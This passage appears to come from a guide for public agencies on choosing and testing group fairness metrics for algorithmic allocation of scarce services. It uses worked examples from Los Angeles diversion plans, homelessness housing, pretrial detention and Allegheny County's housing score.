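The selection rate and recall both measure the share of people with a claim to help who are selected, and differ only in who is counted as having a claim. Anyone who wants equal selection rates in Los Angeles has to believe that a person who will not return has as strong a claim to a plan as a person who will. Precision is calculated only from the people selected, so it is a poor measure of whether an assistive programme shares its help fairly. It is more useful in a punitive programme, where an agency may want to know whether the people who bear the burden were correctly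 selected.

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) makes the same connection but measures harm instead of benefit. Under equal selection rates, the harm is going without a place, while under equal recall it is going without a place when in need, which the false negative rate measures.

Deciding who has a claim matters as much as setting the benefits. Suppose the office agrees that a plan is worth 1 to a person who returns and nothing to anyone else, and averages this over everyone in each group. With 75 places for each group, the average benefit is 4.5% in both, which looks fair. Now suppose the office describes the same facts as harms, giving −1 to a person who returns without a plan and 0 to everyone else. The averages become −15.5% in group A and −5.5% in group B. Both descriptions give a plan the same value, but the second also counts being in need as part of the harm, and more people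 in group A are in need. If the office compares only people who return, both descriptions give the same gap of 22.5 percentage points. This is a good reason to restrict the comparison to people in need.

An agency that wants equality does not have to put an exact value on its help. Baumann and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every benefit, or multiplying every benefit by the same positive number, does not change whether two groups are equal. Equal recall corresponds to equal benefit provided that a place makes some difference to a person in need and that difference is the same in both groups.

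### Principles other than equality

All the usual parity metrics are based on the assumption that a just distribution is an equal one. The framework also allows an agency to help the worst-off group as much as possible ("maximin", associated with the philosopher John Rawls), to give extra weight to the worst-off group ("prioritarianism"), or to guarantee every group a minimum ("sufficientarianism"). The table below applies each principle to the 150 places in the worked example, using recall as the measure of benefit.

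| Principle | Rule | Places for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Recall is the same in both groups | 100 and 50 |
| Help the worst-off group | Make the lower recall as high as possible | 100 and 50 |
| Extra weight for the worst-off group | Maximise w × lower recall + higher recall, with w above 1 | 100 and 50 if w is above 2, but 0 and 150 if w is below 2 |
| Guaranteed minimum | Recall is at least 25% in each group | At least 84 and 42, with 24 left to place anywhere |

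Equalising recall across groups and maximising the recall of the worst-off group lead to the same list. As long as one group has lower recall, moving a place to it raises the minimum, so the minimum is highest when recall is equal.

The extra-weight formula adds up group averages without accounting for how many people each one represents. Each additional place raises recall by 0.6 percentage points in group B but by only 0.3 points in group A, which has twice as many people in need. Unless w is above 2, the formula therefore gives its highest score when every place goes to group B and none to group A. An agency that wants to use the extra-weight principle should first weight each group by the number of people in need.

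Equality can conflict with helping the worst-off group when selection sometimes hurts people. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug with side effects that are more common in a minority group. Over one year, a patient who takes the drug without side effects loses no healthy life, an untreated patient loses 0.4 years, and a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8 years. Treatment is therefore worthwhile for patients with more than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. The hospital treats exactly those patients, so it treats a smaller share of the minority group. To equalise treatment rates, it would have to treat minority patients with, say, a 40% chance, who would lose 0.48 years on average instead of 0.4. It might also refuse majority patients with a 60% chance, who would lose 0.4 years instead of 0.32. Both groups would then be worse off, which philosophers call "levelling down".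 Making the worst-off group as well off as possible would avoid this outcome.

Putting more realistic benefits in the table does not prevent levelling down if the agency still insists on equality. Wilms and Heitz simulate a treatment that is worth 1 to patients with a disease and −1 to patients without it. In most of the best compromises between the decision maker's aims and equal average benefit, the rule for one group treats the patients least likely to have the disease and withholds treatment from those who would gain most.

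### Policy statements and their metrics

Few officials would state a goal as a ratio, so the table below pairs each kind of statement they might make with a metric and shows what choosing that metric commits the agency to.

| Policy statement | Metric | What the agency has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| "Every community should get the same share of its people into the programme." | Selection rate | Need does not affect who has a claim |
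| "People who need help should have the same chance of getting it in every group." | Recall | Groups with more need get more places |
| "We want to narrow the gap between groups." | Recall in proportion to the base rate | People in need have different chances in different groups |
| "No group should fall below a basic level of service." | Recall, with a minimum | Groups can be unequal above the minimum |
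| "Among the people we turn away, need should be equally rare in every group." | False omission rate | The measure ignores how many people in need get help |
| "Innocent people should run the same risk of a check in every group." | False positive rate | More checks may turn out to be mistaken in one group than in another |
| "When we check people, we should be wrong equally often in every group." | False discovery rate | Innocent people may run a higher risk in one group |
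| "No community should bear more mistaken checks for its size than another." | False positive share | Innocent people run a higher risk in groups with a high base rate |

Amsterdam chose the last of these metrics for its welfare fraud checks.

Every metric in the table except the selection rate depends on the recorded outcome. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* reserves equal selection rates for cases, such as access to education, where people do not agree on a true outcome and the available records are probably prejudiced. An agency that distrusts its target that much should also ask whether it can justify ranking people by it.

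### What the method assumes

The Los Angeles argument depends on the belief that plans help people. If a plan's conditions instead made people more likely to fail and end up back in court, equal recall would share that harm equally, and the metric would look the same. This follows from Baumann and colleagues' result, because parity requires only that selection make a difference, good or bad.

Some actions both help and burden people. A child welfare visit may protect a child and distress a parent, so staff should complete a separate table for each of them. The two tables may lead to different metrics. The Fairness Tree gives little guidance here, and Rodolfa and colleagues say that cases where disparities in both kinds of error do real harm need more research. The results of Wilms and Heitz cover only one fairness score at a time, so they do not apply to a combined requirement such as equalised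 odds. A practical compromise is to equalise the metric that measures the worse harm and limit how unequal the other may become.

A single table also assumes that a place is worth the same to everyone in a cell. Baumann and colleagues allow a separate table for each group, which an agency would need if its service worked better for some groups than for others. Even then, the metric is an average and can hide differences within a group. Black and white defendants could have equal recall while nearly all the plans for Black defendants went to men. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that putting realistic numbers in the cells is difficult too. Equality needs little precision, but the result in the cancer example depends on whether side effects take away 0.8 years or 0.5.

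### The objection to equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. They begin with a judge deciding which defendants to detain before trial. Suppose detaining a defendant does harm c and preventing a violent crime brings benefit b. Detention is then worthwhile when the defendant's probability of committing a violent crime, r, satisfies r × b ≥ c. The judge should therefore detain everyone whose risk is at least c ÷ b, whatever their group.

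This rule holds everyone to the same standard but usually produces unequal error rates. Suppose the cut-off is 25% and there are two groups of 1,000 defendants. In the first group, 100 people have a 30% risk, and in the second, 300 do. Everyone else has a 10% risk. The judge detains everyone with a 30% risk. Of the people who would not have committed a violent crime, the judge detains 8% in the first group (70 of 880) and 25% in the second (210 of 840). To equalise these rates, the judge would have to detain some people with a 10% risk in the first group or release some people with a 30% risk in the second. An error rate is an average over many people, most of whom are not close to the cut-off, so it can't show whether the cut-off was fair. Economists call this the problem of "infra-marginality".

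Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the harm of equalising false positive rates with the COMPAS data from Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They suppose that the right cut-off for everyone is 25%, so society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would then use cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two figures, but the rest of the argument requires this order.) Judges would detain some white defendants whose risk is below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk is above it. If most of the resulting crimes took place in Black communities, those communities would suffer too.

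A false positive rate can also improve for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the risk scores for Black defendants less informative, until an accuracy measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance fell from 0.76 to 0.57. This equalised the false positive rates, but judges would no longer have detained the riskiest Black defendants. In another example, prosecutors start charging many more Black people with minor drug offences, and judges release them because they are at low risk of violence. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls because its denominator now includes more people who will not commit a violent crime, even though the policy has hurt Black people.

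These are strong reasons not to impose equal error rates on pretrial detention, as a bill in Idaho proposed in 2019 (it did not pass). They are weaker reasons not to require equal recall in a small assistive programme. The judge's cut-off marks the point where detention stops being worthwhile, whereas the cut-off in Los Angeles is where the 150 places run out. Nearly all the people who returned in the first half of 2017 were below it, and plans could have helped them too. Moving a place from one group to another therefore does not impose a harmful decision on anyone, although more plans may go unused. Equal recall also cannot leave both groups worse served if the office fills all 150 places and takes the highest-risk people within each group, because it can then raise recall in one group only by taking places from the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel list scarce resources among the exceptions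 to their argument, and say policymakers might then put certain groups first.

A later version of the paper, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), extends the objection to scarce places. It contrasts diabetes screening, which could in principle cover everyone, with college admissions, which cannot. It proves that several common fairness definitions almost always lead to an admissions policy that is worse than some alternative on both academic preparation and diversity. Because attending a college affects whether a student graduates, the definitions used for admissions compare what would happen with and without a place. The Los Angeles model predicts whether someone will return, which happens before a plan takes effect, so the proof does not carry over directly to equal recall. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend that agencies weigh the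 consequences of each policy instead of imposing a formal definition. An agency can begin with the table of consequences, then compare the list with equal recall to others close to it before insisting on exact parity.

A remaining objection is that separate cut-offs treat people with similar risks differently. Rodolfa and colleagues reply that any method that gives up some accuracy to make a list fairer does the same. If an agency chooses a less accurate model because its results are more equal, some people whom the more accurate model would have selected lose their places. With separate cut-offs, the agency can see who loses a place.

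## Test the metric at the programme's real size

Even a metric correctly derived from the harms of an agency's errors can be useless if the programme is small. Before adopting a metric, staff should calculate it for three lists of the programme's actual length: a random list, the model's list and a perfect list. If the three results are nearly identical, no choice of names can change the metric much.

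### What 150 places can change

In Los Angeles, 18,374 of the 415,614 eligible people returned in the first half of 2017, and 109 of them were on the model's list of 150.

| Metric | Random list | Model's list | Perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4.4% | 73% | 100% |
| Recall | 0.04% | 0.59% | 0.82% |
| False negative rate | 99.96% | 99.41% | 99.18% |
| False omission rate | 4.42% | 4.40% | 4.39% |

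The model is 16 times as good as chance at finding people who will return, but it barely changes the false omission rate. However the office chooses people for the list, 415,464 are left off, and the share of them who return is almost exactly the base rate of 4.42%.

The same holds within each group, so the office cannot equalise false omission rates. Suppose 5% of one group of 100,000 people return and 4% of another. To bring the first group's false omission rate down to 4%, the office would have to select x people, all of whom return, such that

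(5,000 − x) ÷ (100,000 − x) = 0.04.

The answer is 1,042 people, about seven times the programme's capacity, with nobody selected from the other group. In Los Angeles, the recall targets that Rodolfa and colleagues calculated imply that Black people returned at about 1.6 times the rate of white people. Their false omission rates would have had about the same ratio under any list of 150, so an official tracking this metric would in effect be tracking base rates.

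The office can equalise false negative rates, which is the same as equalising recall, but recall shows the disparity more clearly. If recall is 0.8% in one group and 0.4% in another, a person in need in the first group is twice as likely to get a plan, yet the false negative rates, 99.2% and 99.6%, look almost equal. This is why Rodolfa and colleagues report recall.

The problem is much smaller when capacity is close to need. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county can help 100 tenants facing eviction each month, and about 75 people in each monthly cohort become homeless within a year. The model's recall averages 22%, so its false negative rate averages 78%, and a large gap between groups would be visible in either metric.

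### Ratios and differences

When groups have equal recall, the ratio is 1 and the difference is 0. But the two measures differ in how far from parity they place an unequal list, which matters once an agency sets a tolerance or reports a trend.

A tolerance in percentage points can be meaningless when a programme has few places. Suppose 6,000 people in one Los Angeles group return. If the office gave that group all 150 places and every selection was correct, the group's recall would be 2.5% and every other group's would be zero. That 2.5-point gap would pass a five-point tolerance.

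The next table shows how the measures diverge as places become scarcer. It assumes two groups of equal size whose risk scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.5 in group A and 0 in group B. The agency selects everyone above a single cut-off.

| Cut-off | Selected in A | Selected in B | Ratio of A to B | Difference | Ratio of B to A among those not selected |
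|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 1.9 | 15 points | 1.22 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.9 | 4.4 points | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.62% | 0.13% | 4.6 | 0.5 points | 1.005 |

The groups are the same in every row. As the cut-off rises, the ratio of their selection rates more than doubles, the difference between those rates falls almost to zero, and the ratio of their rates of missing out approaches 1.

Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, argues that all these measures mislead, using groups whose distributions are half a standard deviation apart. He imagines four employers who set different cut-offs for the same applicants. Ranking the employers by the ratio of the groups' hiring rates reverses the order given by the ratio of their rejection rates, and ranking them by the difference between the rates gives a third order. Scanlan proposes inferring the gap between the group averages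 from each pair of rates, which is 0.5 standard deviations in every row above.

Scanlan's measure suits an agency that wants to know whether two groups' circumstances have converged while its capacity changed. He acknowledges that it assumes roughly normal distributions. It is less suited to judging how a programme shares its places, because with the same gap of 0.5, a member of group B can have half the chance of a place that a member of group A has, or less than a quarter.

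For that purpose, *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) favours ratios because differences understate disparities when rates are low. It also notes that ratios match established practice, such as relative risk in epidemiology and the US "four-fifths rule" in employment, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Early research on non-discriminatory machine learning nevertheless used differences more than any other measure, according to *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015).

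The normalised difference, one of the measures in Žliobaitė's survey, accounts for the number of places by dividing the actual difference by the largest one possible with that many places. In the table above it rises from 0.32 to 0.49 and then 0.64, so a difference adjusted for scarcity moves in the same direction as the ratio.

The choice also affects how an agency describes its progress. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) shows that absolute and relative disparities can move in opposite directions when rates rise or fall in both groups. An agency that expanded its programme from the third row of the table to the second could truthfully report either that the gap had grown ninefold or that the ratio had fallen from 4.6 to 2.9, so it should choose the measure before it sees the results. A ratio of recalls is the better test of whether people in need have similar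 chances, and the number of people behind it shows how many the difference affects. With 6,000 people in need in each group, recall of 0.8% and 0.4% means 48 plans for one group and 24 for the other.

### Strict ranking and fixed shares

Scarcity can also change the disparity itself, depending on how an agency sets priorities. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two rules. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, and holds a lottery in the category where places run out. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed proportion of the places.

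They apply both rules to shelter data from a large North American city, with families ranked above single adults. With housing for 5% of people (468 places), strict ranking houses 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of other people, because refugee claimants are more likely to be in families. The difference is 1.1 percentage points, but it makes refugee claimants 26% more likely to be housed. Giving families 70% of the places and single adults 30% cuts that advantage to 13%.

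Moon and Guha warn that ratios under strict ranking can become "explosive" when places are very scarce. In one of their examples, two groups have rates of 40% and 1%, and a small budget increase adds one point to each. The difference stays at 39 points while the ratio falls from 40 to about 20. This happens only when one group is almost absent from the top categories. In the shelter example, the ratio is the same at every budget too small to house all the families. Weighted shares also have a drawback, because they move places away from the people the policy ranks first. Whether that is fairer depends on whether the ranking reflects need.

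### The "accuracy trap"

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, extend the argument to models that score individuals. They assume that true risk follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and that the group averages differ by Δ. The model's score combines true risk with random noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two within a group. The agency selects everyone whose score is above t. When t is high, the ratio of the selection rates, D, follows

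D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ).

The formula comes from the shape of the bell curve. Far from the average, the share of a group above the cut-off depends mainly on the height of its curve there. Dividing one group's height by the other's cancels the terms in t² and leaves t × ρ × Δ in the exponent. Scarcity raises t and accuracy raises ρ, and because the two are multiplied, each strengthens the effect of the other. Noise in the predictions gives members of the lower-scoring group some chance of selection.

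The ratio grows exponentially with the cut-off, but the cut-off rises slowly as the number of places falls. In the earlier table, cutting places from 4.5% of people to 0.4% raises the ratio from 2.9 to 4.6.

Moon and colleagues tested the formula on simulated scores and two real datasets. The cancer model predicts, without using race, which US breast cancer patients will die of the disease within five years. The child welfare score comes from a language model that classified 37,201 case notes from a Toronto agency by whether each one recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score is the share of its notes that recorded no progress.

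| Data | Groups compared | Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Ratio with places for 25% | Ratio with places for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10,000 people in each | 0.50 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Breast cancer | 16,820 Black and 118,662 White patients | 0.38 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Child welfare | 178 inner and 405 outer Toronto families | 0.26 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

The ratio rises with scarcity in all three cases. When the researchers added random noise to the scores, the ratios became flatter, which supports the claim about accuracy. However, adding noise to an existing score differs from building a better model from better data.

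Normal distributions would produce a ratio of about 2.1 for cancer, which is close to the observed result, but only about 1.7 for child welfare. The observed child welfare ratio of 2.9 comes from places for 29 families, about 16 from inner Toronto and 13 from outer Toronto, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 5.7. The child welfare data therefore support the direction of the effect but provide little evidence about its size.

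A more basic difficulty is that both papers measure selection rates. In an assistive programme, a higher selection rate for a group with more need may be exactly what the agency wants. The identity behind the metrics gives

ratio of recalls = ratio of selection rates × ratio of precisions ÷ ratio of base rates.

In the cancer data, 10.7% of Black patients and 5.5% of White patients died of breast cancer within five years, a ratio of 1.96. With places for 5% of patients, the model selects Black patients at 1.98 times the rate of White patients. If precision is the same in both groups, recall is almost equal, and equal recall requires a disparity in selection rates of about this size. With places for 25%, the ratio of selection rates is 1.6, and on the same assumption recall would be about 18% lower for Black patients than for White patients.

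That will not happen everywhere. In the example with two bell curves, if the score is perfect and everyone with a risk above 1 is in need, a cut-off of 2 gives recall of 22% in group A and 14% in group B. A cut-off of 3 gives 2.0% and 0.9%. The ratio of recalls rises from 1.5 to 2.4 because group A has more of the most severe cases. The trap can therefore affect recall too, so an agency has to check recall at its own capacity. It also has to decide whether people with the most severe need have a stronger claim than others in need.

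Moon and colleagues advise agencies to report the disparity over a range of capacities and levels of accuracy, as a stress test for budget cuts. This is good advice, provided that an agency aiming for equal recall reports recall. They also suggest replacing precise ranks with broad bands and a lottery within each band. That would weaken the effect but give some places to people at lower risk. Separate cut-offs can equalise recall while still taking the highest-scoring people within each group.

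### How few people a ratio rests on

Recall in Los Angeles has 18,374 people in its denominator but only 109 in its numerator, and the office has to divide those 109 among several groups. If 6,000 people return in each of two groups, and the list includes 40 from one and 30 from the other, recall is 0.67% and 0.50%, a ratio of 1.33.

The office has counted everyone, so it knows what happened in that half-year. It does not know how much of the gap came from chance and how much would recur. The usual approximation starts with the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio:

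√(1/40 − 1/6,000 + 1/30 − 1/6,000) = 0.24.

Multiplying and dividing the ratio by exp(1.96 × 0.24), or 1.6, gives a 95% interval from 0.83 to 2.14. The first group's underlying recall could be lower than the second's or more than twice as high. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 and 30 correct selections, not the large denominators. With the same total of 70, the split would have to reach 44 and 26 before the interval excluded equal recall.

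Allegheny County's model has much higher recall but makes even fewer correct selections, about 20 a month. Its recall ranges from 16% to 34% across test periods. If the model finds 16 of 75 people, the Wilson score interval, which the software toolbox *meval* (2025) uses for such rates, runs from about 14% to 32%. Chance alone could therefore explain most of the variation between periods, even before anyone divides the results by race or gender.

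Chance also makes disparities look larger than they are. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that common summaries of the gaps between groups are biased upwards, most of all when some groups are small. The measured variance across groups equals, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so groups with identical underlying performance still appear to differ. If two Los Angeles groups had the same underlying recall and about 35 correct selections each, the ratio of the higher measured recall to the lower would average about 1.2. This fair model would fail a four-fifths test on recall in more than a third of half-years.

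Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a model rejects 90% of people, then even if every member of a group is rejected, the group needs at least 35 members for the data to show a disadvantage at the usual 5% level. By the same reasoning, at Los Angeles's recall of 0.59%, a group in which fewer than about 620 people return could be missing from the list entirely by chance.

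*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a disparity that sampling noise cannot explain, and counting nothing if the interval includes zero. This prevents false alarms, but a small group would almost always score zero, however badly the programme served it. As Žliobaitė warns, failing to detect discrimination does not prove that there is none. Lum and colleagues note that dropping small groups from the analysis can further marginalise them. An agency should instead publish these groups' counts with an interval and state that the data are inconclusive.

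Pooling several periods helps. Rodolfa and colleagues tested the Los Angeles models every six months from January 2012 to January 2017, on 11 dates in total. The table shows what would happen if the 40 and 30 correct selections recurred on all 11 dates.

| Half-years pooled | Correct selections | Ratio of recalls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 and 30 | 1.33 | 0.83 to 2.14 |
| 4 | 160 and 120 | 1.33 | 1.05 to 1.69 |
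| 11 | 440 and 330 | 1.33 | 1.16 to 1.54 |

Staff should add up the counts before calculating the ratio, because an average of 11 noisy ratios would tend to be too high. The intervals are still somewhat too narrow if the same people appear on several lists, since their results are not independent. Pooling can also hide a change in policing or record-keeping that has made the older periods a poor guide. Nor does it correct errors in recording people's groups. In simulations, *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) finds that larger samples reduce sampling error in a group's false negative rate but leave the bias from inaccurate group data unchanged.

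Results for each period are therefore worth keeping alongside the pooled figure. In Johnson County, Rodolfa and colleagues found that the unadjusted models' recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people across the test periods. Chance is unlikely to produce such a gap repeatedly. Comparisons involving Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort, varied much more, even with 500 places.

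## Decide whether to measure selection, receipt or results

An agency can compare groups by whom staff select for a service, who receives it, or how it affects them. In the Los Angeles diversion programme, the office selects a person by preparing a plan for them, the person receives the service when the office uses that plan in a new case, and the result is whether the person then stays out of the criminal justice system. The office's metric, recall, applies to selection. Even with equal recall, one group could do worse than others if courts accept its members' plans less often or if the plans refer them to less suitable services.

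### Stages in Los Angeles homelessness services

*Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines fairness separately for each stage, using homelessness services in Los Angeles County as an example. In 2022 the county had more than 69,000 homeless people and about 30,000 permanent housing units. People who want housing answer a questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, and get a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Case managers use the score to recommend permanent supportive housing for people with severe needs and rapid rehousing for people with moderate needs. Whether someone then gets a home depends on vacancies and landlords. The result might be measured by whether the person becomes homeless again within 24 months.

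In 2018 a committee of the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority reported that the system seemed to match Black and white people to housing at equal rates. But Black people returned to homelessness more often than any other racial or ethnic group. Caseworkers have also described many cases where they recommended a Black person for housing and no landlord would accept them. Comparing recommendations alone would not reveal either problem.

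| Stage | What to compare across groups | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Share of the group recommended for each type of housing | Staff could favour the least vulnerable people in every group |
| From recommendation to receipt | Among people recommended for one type, share who get something else or nothing | Equal overall shares can hide worse treatment of equally vulnerable people |
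| Receipt | Share of the group that gets each type of housing | Landlords and vacancies are partly outside the agency's control |
| Results | Share of the group with a good outcome | Depends on people's situation beforehand and on how well the service works |

Jo and colleagues call equality in the second row "equalised faithfulness". In the diversion programme, it would mean that when people who have a plan return on a new case, the office uses the plan equally often in every group.

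Each comparison also has a conditional version, which compares only people with the same vulnerability score. Jo and colleagues favour this version for recommendations and receipt, because it stops an agency from meeting the target with the wrong people. For results they favour the overall comparison. Black people in Los Angeles more often have high risk scores, so equal results at each score would still leave them with worse results as a group.

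### Why equal shares rarely give equal results

Suppose two groups of equal size, X and Y, share enough housing for half their combined members. In group X, 50% of people return to homelessness without housing and 30% with it. In group Y, the figures are 40% and 10%.

| Aim | Share housed in X and Y | Returns in X and Y | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% and 50% | 40% and 25% | 32.5% |
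| Equal results | 80% and 20% | 34% and 34% | 34% |
| Fewest returns | None and all | 50% and 10% | 30% |
| Highest risk first | All and none | 30% and 40% | 35% |

With 1,000 people in each group, equalising results leads to 680 returns to homelessness, 80 more than the minimum. Giving priority to group X, which is at higher risk, leads to the most returns, 700, because housing helps group X less than it helps group Y.

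The conflict between the first two rows follows from a short equation. Let b be the share of a group that stays housed without the programme, e the number of percentage points that housing adds, and h the share of the group that gets housing. The group's success rate is b + h × e. If h is the same in both groups, their results are equal only when

h × (effect in X − effect in Y) = b in Y − b in X.

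In the example this becomes h × (20 − 30) = 60 − 50, so h would have to be −100%. In general, the group that does worse without housing has to gain more from it, by exactly enough to close the gap. An agency deciding who gets a home doesn't control how well each group does without housing or how much each gains from it. This is why fairness in allocation and fairness in outcomes are usually incompatible, the first of Jo and colleagues' four results.

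The equation uses each group's average effect, so it applies to an agency that houses a typical cross-section of each group. Knowing who benefits can narrow the gap. If half the people in X would gain 40 points from housing and the rest nothing, and staff could identify those who would gain, returns in X under equal shares would be 30% instead of 40%.

The other three results concern the information that an agency uses.

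- Allocating by a vulnerability score usually leaves unequal results, even if the score is perfectly calibrated.
- Using details beyond a person's risk and expected benefit can make results more equal, even if the agency leaves out group membership.
- Using group membership together with risk and expected benefit can make results as equal as the available information allows.

The first of these matters most in practice, because US federal guidance tells local services to put the most vulnerable people first. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another are at high risk of returning to homelessness. In both groups, 60% of high-risk people and 20% of low-risk people return, so the same score predicts the same risk. The overall rates of return are 44% and 28%. If the agency houses every high-risk person and this lowers their rate to 40%, the overall rates fall to 32% and 24%. An eight-point gap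 remains, even though the agency treated people with the same score identically.

Jo and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agency gives equal chances to people who would benefit equally. This can bring groups' results closer together, but the agency gives up the principle of serving the most vulnerable first. They acknowledge that using group membership directly is often unlawful.

### What unequal effects mean for recall

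The diversion programme's case for equal recall assumes that plans work equally well for everyone, which Rodolfa and colleagues say the office needs to verify. In the housing example, equal recall widens the disparity between groups if housing works better for one than the other. Suppose staff cannot tell who within a group will return to homelessness, so housing half of each group reaches half of those who would return, and recall is 50% in both. Among the people housed, housing prevents 40% of returns in X but 75% in Y. The overall rate of return therefore falls by a fifth in X and by more than a third in Y, and the ratio of X's rate to Y's rises from 1.25 to 1.6.

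Rodolfa and colleagues advise agencies to look for such differences and use them in designing the service as well as in choosing whom it serves. A better service for group X would help its members without taking homes from anyone in Y, but it might not close the gap. With equal shares, X's rate would match Y's 25% only if housing prevented every return in X.

Equal results also require enough places. Even if every home goes to group X, the agency has to house half the group, or a quarter of all the people in the two groups, before X's rate falls to the 40% that Y has without any housing. The Los Angeles diversion programme reaches fewer than 1% of the people who return in a half-year, so no division of its 150 places could noticeably change a group's overall rate. This is a good reason for the office to set its target at selection, which it controls, and to track receipt and results among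 the people it serves.

Larger programmes have a choice. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) describes interviews in which researchers asked policymakers to consider an AI system that could guarantee either "allocation parity", meaning equal rates of receiving resources, or "outcome parity", meaning equal rates of leaving homelessness.

### Improvement over a baseline, or loss against the best service

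An agency that decides to measure results still has to choose what to compare them with. *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) examines two options. "Improvement" is how much better off people are than they would be with the service that helps them least, which can be no service at all. "Regret" is how much worse off they are than they would be with the service that helps them most.

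In the housing example, both can be measured in percentage points of returns to homelessness.

| Aim | Share housed in X and Y | Improvement in X and Y | Regret in X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% and 50% | 10 and 15 | 10 and 15 |
| Equal improvement | 60% and 40% | 12 and 12 | 8 and 18 |
| Equal regret | 40% and 60% | 8 and 18 | 12 and 12 |

Under equal shares, group Y gains more from the programme (improvement) but also falls further short of what it could have gained (regret), so one official could report that the allocation favours Y and another that it favours X. A group's improvement and regret always add up to the most that housing could do for it, which is 20 points in X and 30 in Y. Both measures can therefore be equal across groups only if these totals are equal. Mashiat and colleagues prove this for any number of services and any capacities. In simplified settings,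 they also find conflicts between measuring improvement as a difference and measuring it as a ratio.

They then looked for the conflict in records of 3,375 homeless households in a US metropolitan area from 2007 to 2014. Each household had received emergency shelter, rapid rehousing or transitional housing, which lasts up to two years and includes intensive support. An earlier study had used a machine-learning model to estimate each household's chance of needing homelessness services again within two years under each option.

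Transitional housing was the best option for 85% of households without children, while rapid rehousing was best for 67% of households with children. The gap between the best and worst options averaged seven percentage points for households without children and four for those with children. The actual allocation favoured households without children by 1.3 points when measured by improvement, but favoured households with children by 1.6 points when measured by regret. It also favoured Black men over white men when measured by improvement, but white men over Black men when measured by regret.

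These gaps are small and depend on a model's estimates of what would have happened to each household under services it did not receive, but they show that the conflict can arise in an ordinary allocation. Improvement is usually a safer measure than regret for a public service. If no existing service does much for a group, its regret will be low even when it gets nothing, so the agency might overlook its need for a different kind of help.

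An agency can achieve equal improvement by helping nobody. *Fair Policy Targeting* (Viviano and Bradic, 2020) proposes first ruling out any allocation that could be changed to benefit one group without harming another, then choosing the fairest of those that remain. This prevents an agency from achieving equality by making one group worse off without helping another. In the housing example, the method rules out leaving homes empty and leads to the 60% and 40% split. It needs reliable estimates of how much each group benefits, preferably from an experiment.

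### A fairer score in Allegheny County

In August 2020 Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, partly because research suggested that the VI-SPDAT was racially biased. The new model uses county records to score homeless people from 1 to 10. Its original version predicted three outcomes over the next year: a jail booking, a mental health hospital stay, and at least four emergency room visits.

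*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,542 assessments of Black and white single adults between January 2018 and March 2022. It counted people as served if a housing provider enrolled them. Enrolment gives people access to support and help finding a home, but does not guarantee that they will get one.

| | Black clients | White clients |
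|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score before the change (1 to 16) | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average score from the new model after the change (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Enrolled before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled after the change | 19.5% | 23.3% |

The new model removed white clients' advantage in the scores, but white clients were still about 1.2 times as likely as Black clients to enrol, as they had been before the change. Staff did follow the new scores, since people with higher scores became much more likely to enrol.

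Much of the remaining gap arose among people who also took a backup questionnaire. Staff use it when the county has too few records on someone, for example because the person moved there recently. They then use the higher of the two scores, so the questionnaire can raise but not lower a person's priority. White clients tended to have fewer records, and 24% of them took the questionnaire, compared with 12% of Black clients. Among those who took it, 30% of white clients and 15% of Black clients enrolled. Black and white clients whom staff ranked by the model's score enrolled at similar rates.

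Only 399 people took the questionnaire, and white clients were more likely to meet other criteria for housing, such as long-term homelessness. After Cheng and colleagues accounted for these criteria, the racial gap among people who took the questionnaire was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the estimate became less precise. They found no clear evidence that the new model had changed enrolment differently for Black and white clients, but could not rule out a moderate effect. The switch to the new model also coincided with the pandemic, when the county altered its housing programmes.

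One of the researchers had led the model's development, and the county commented on a draft but could not block publication. These ties would give the researchers more reason to report success than failure, which makes their finding that the gap persisted somewhat more credible.

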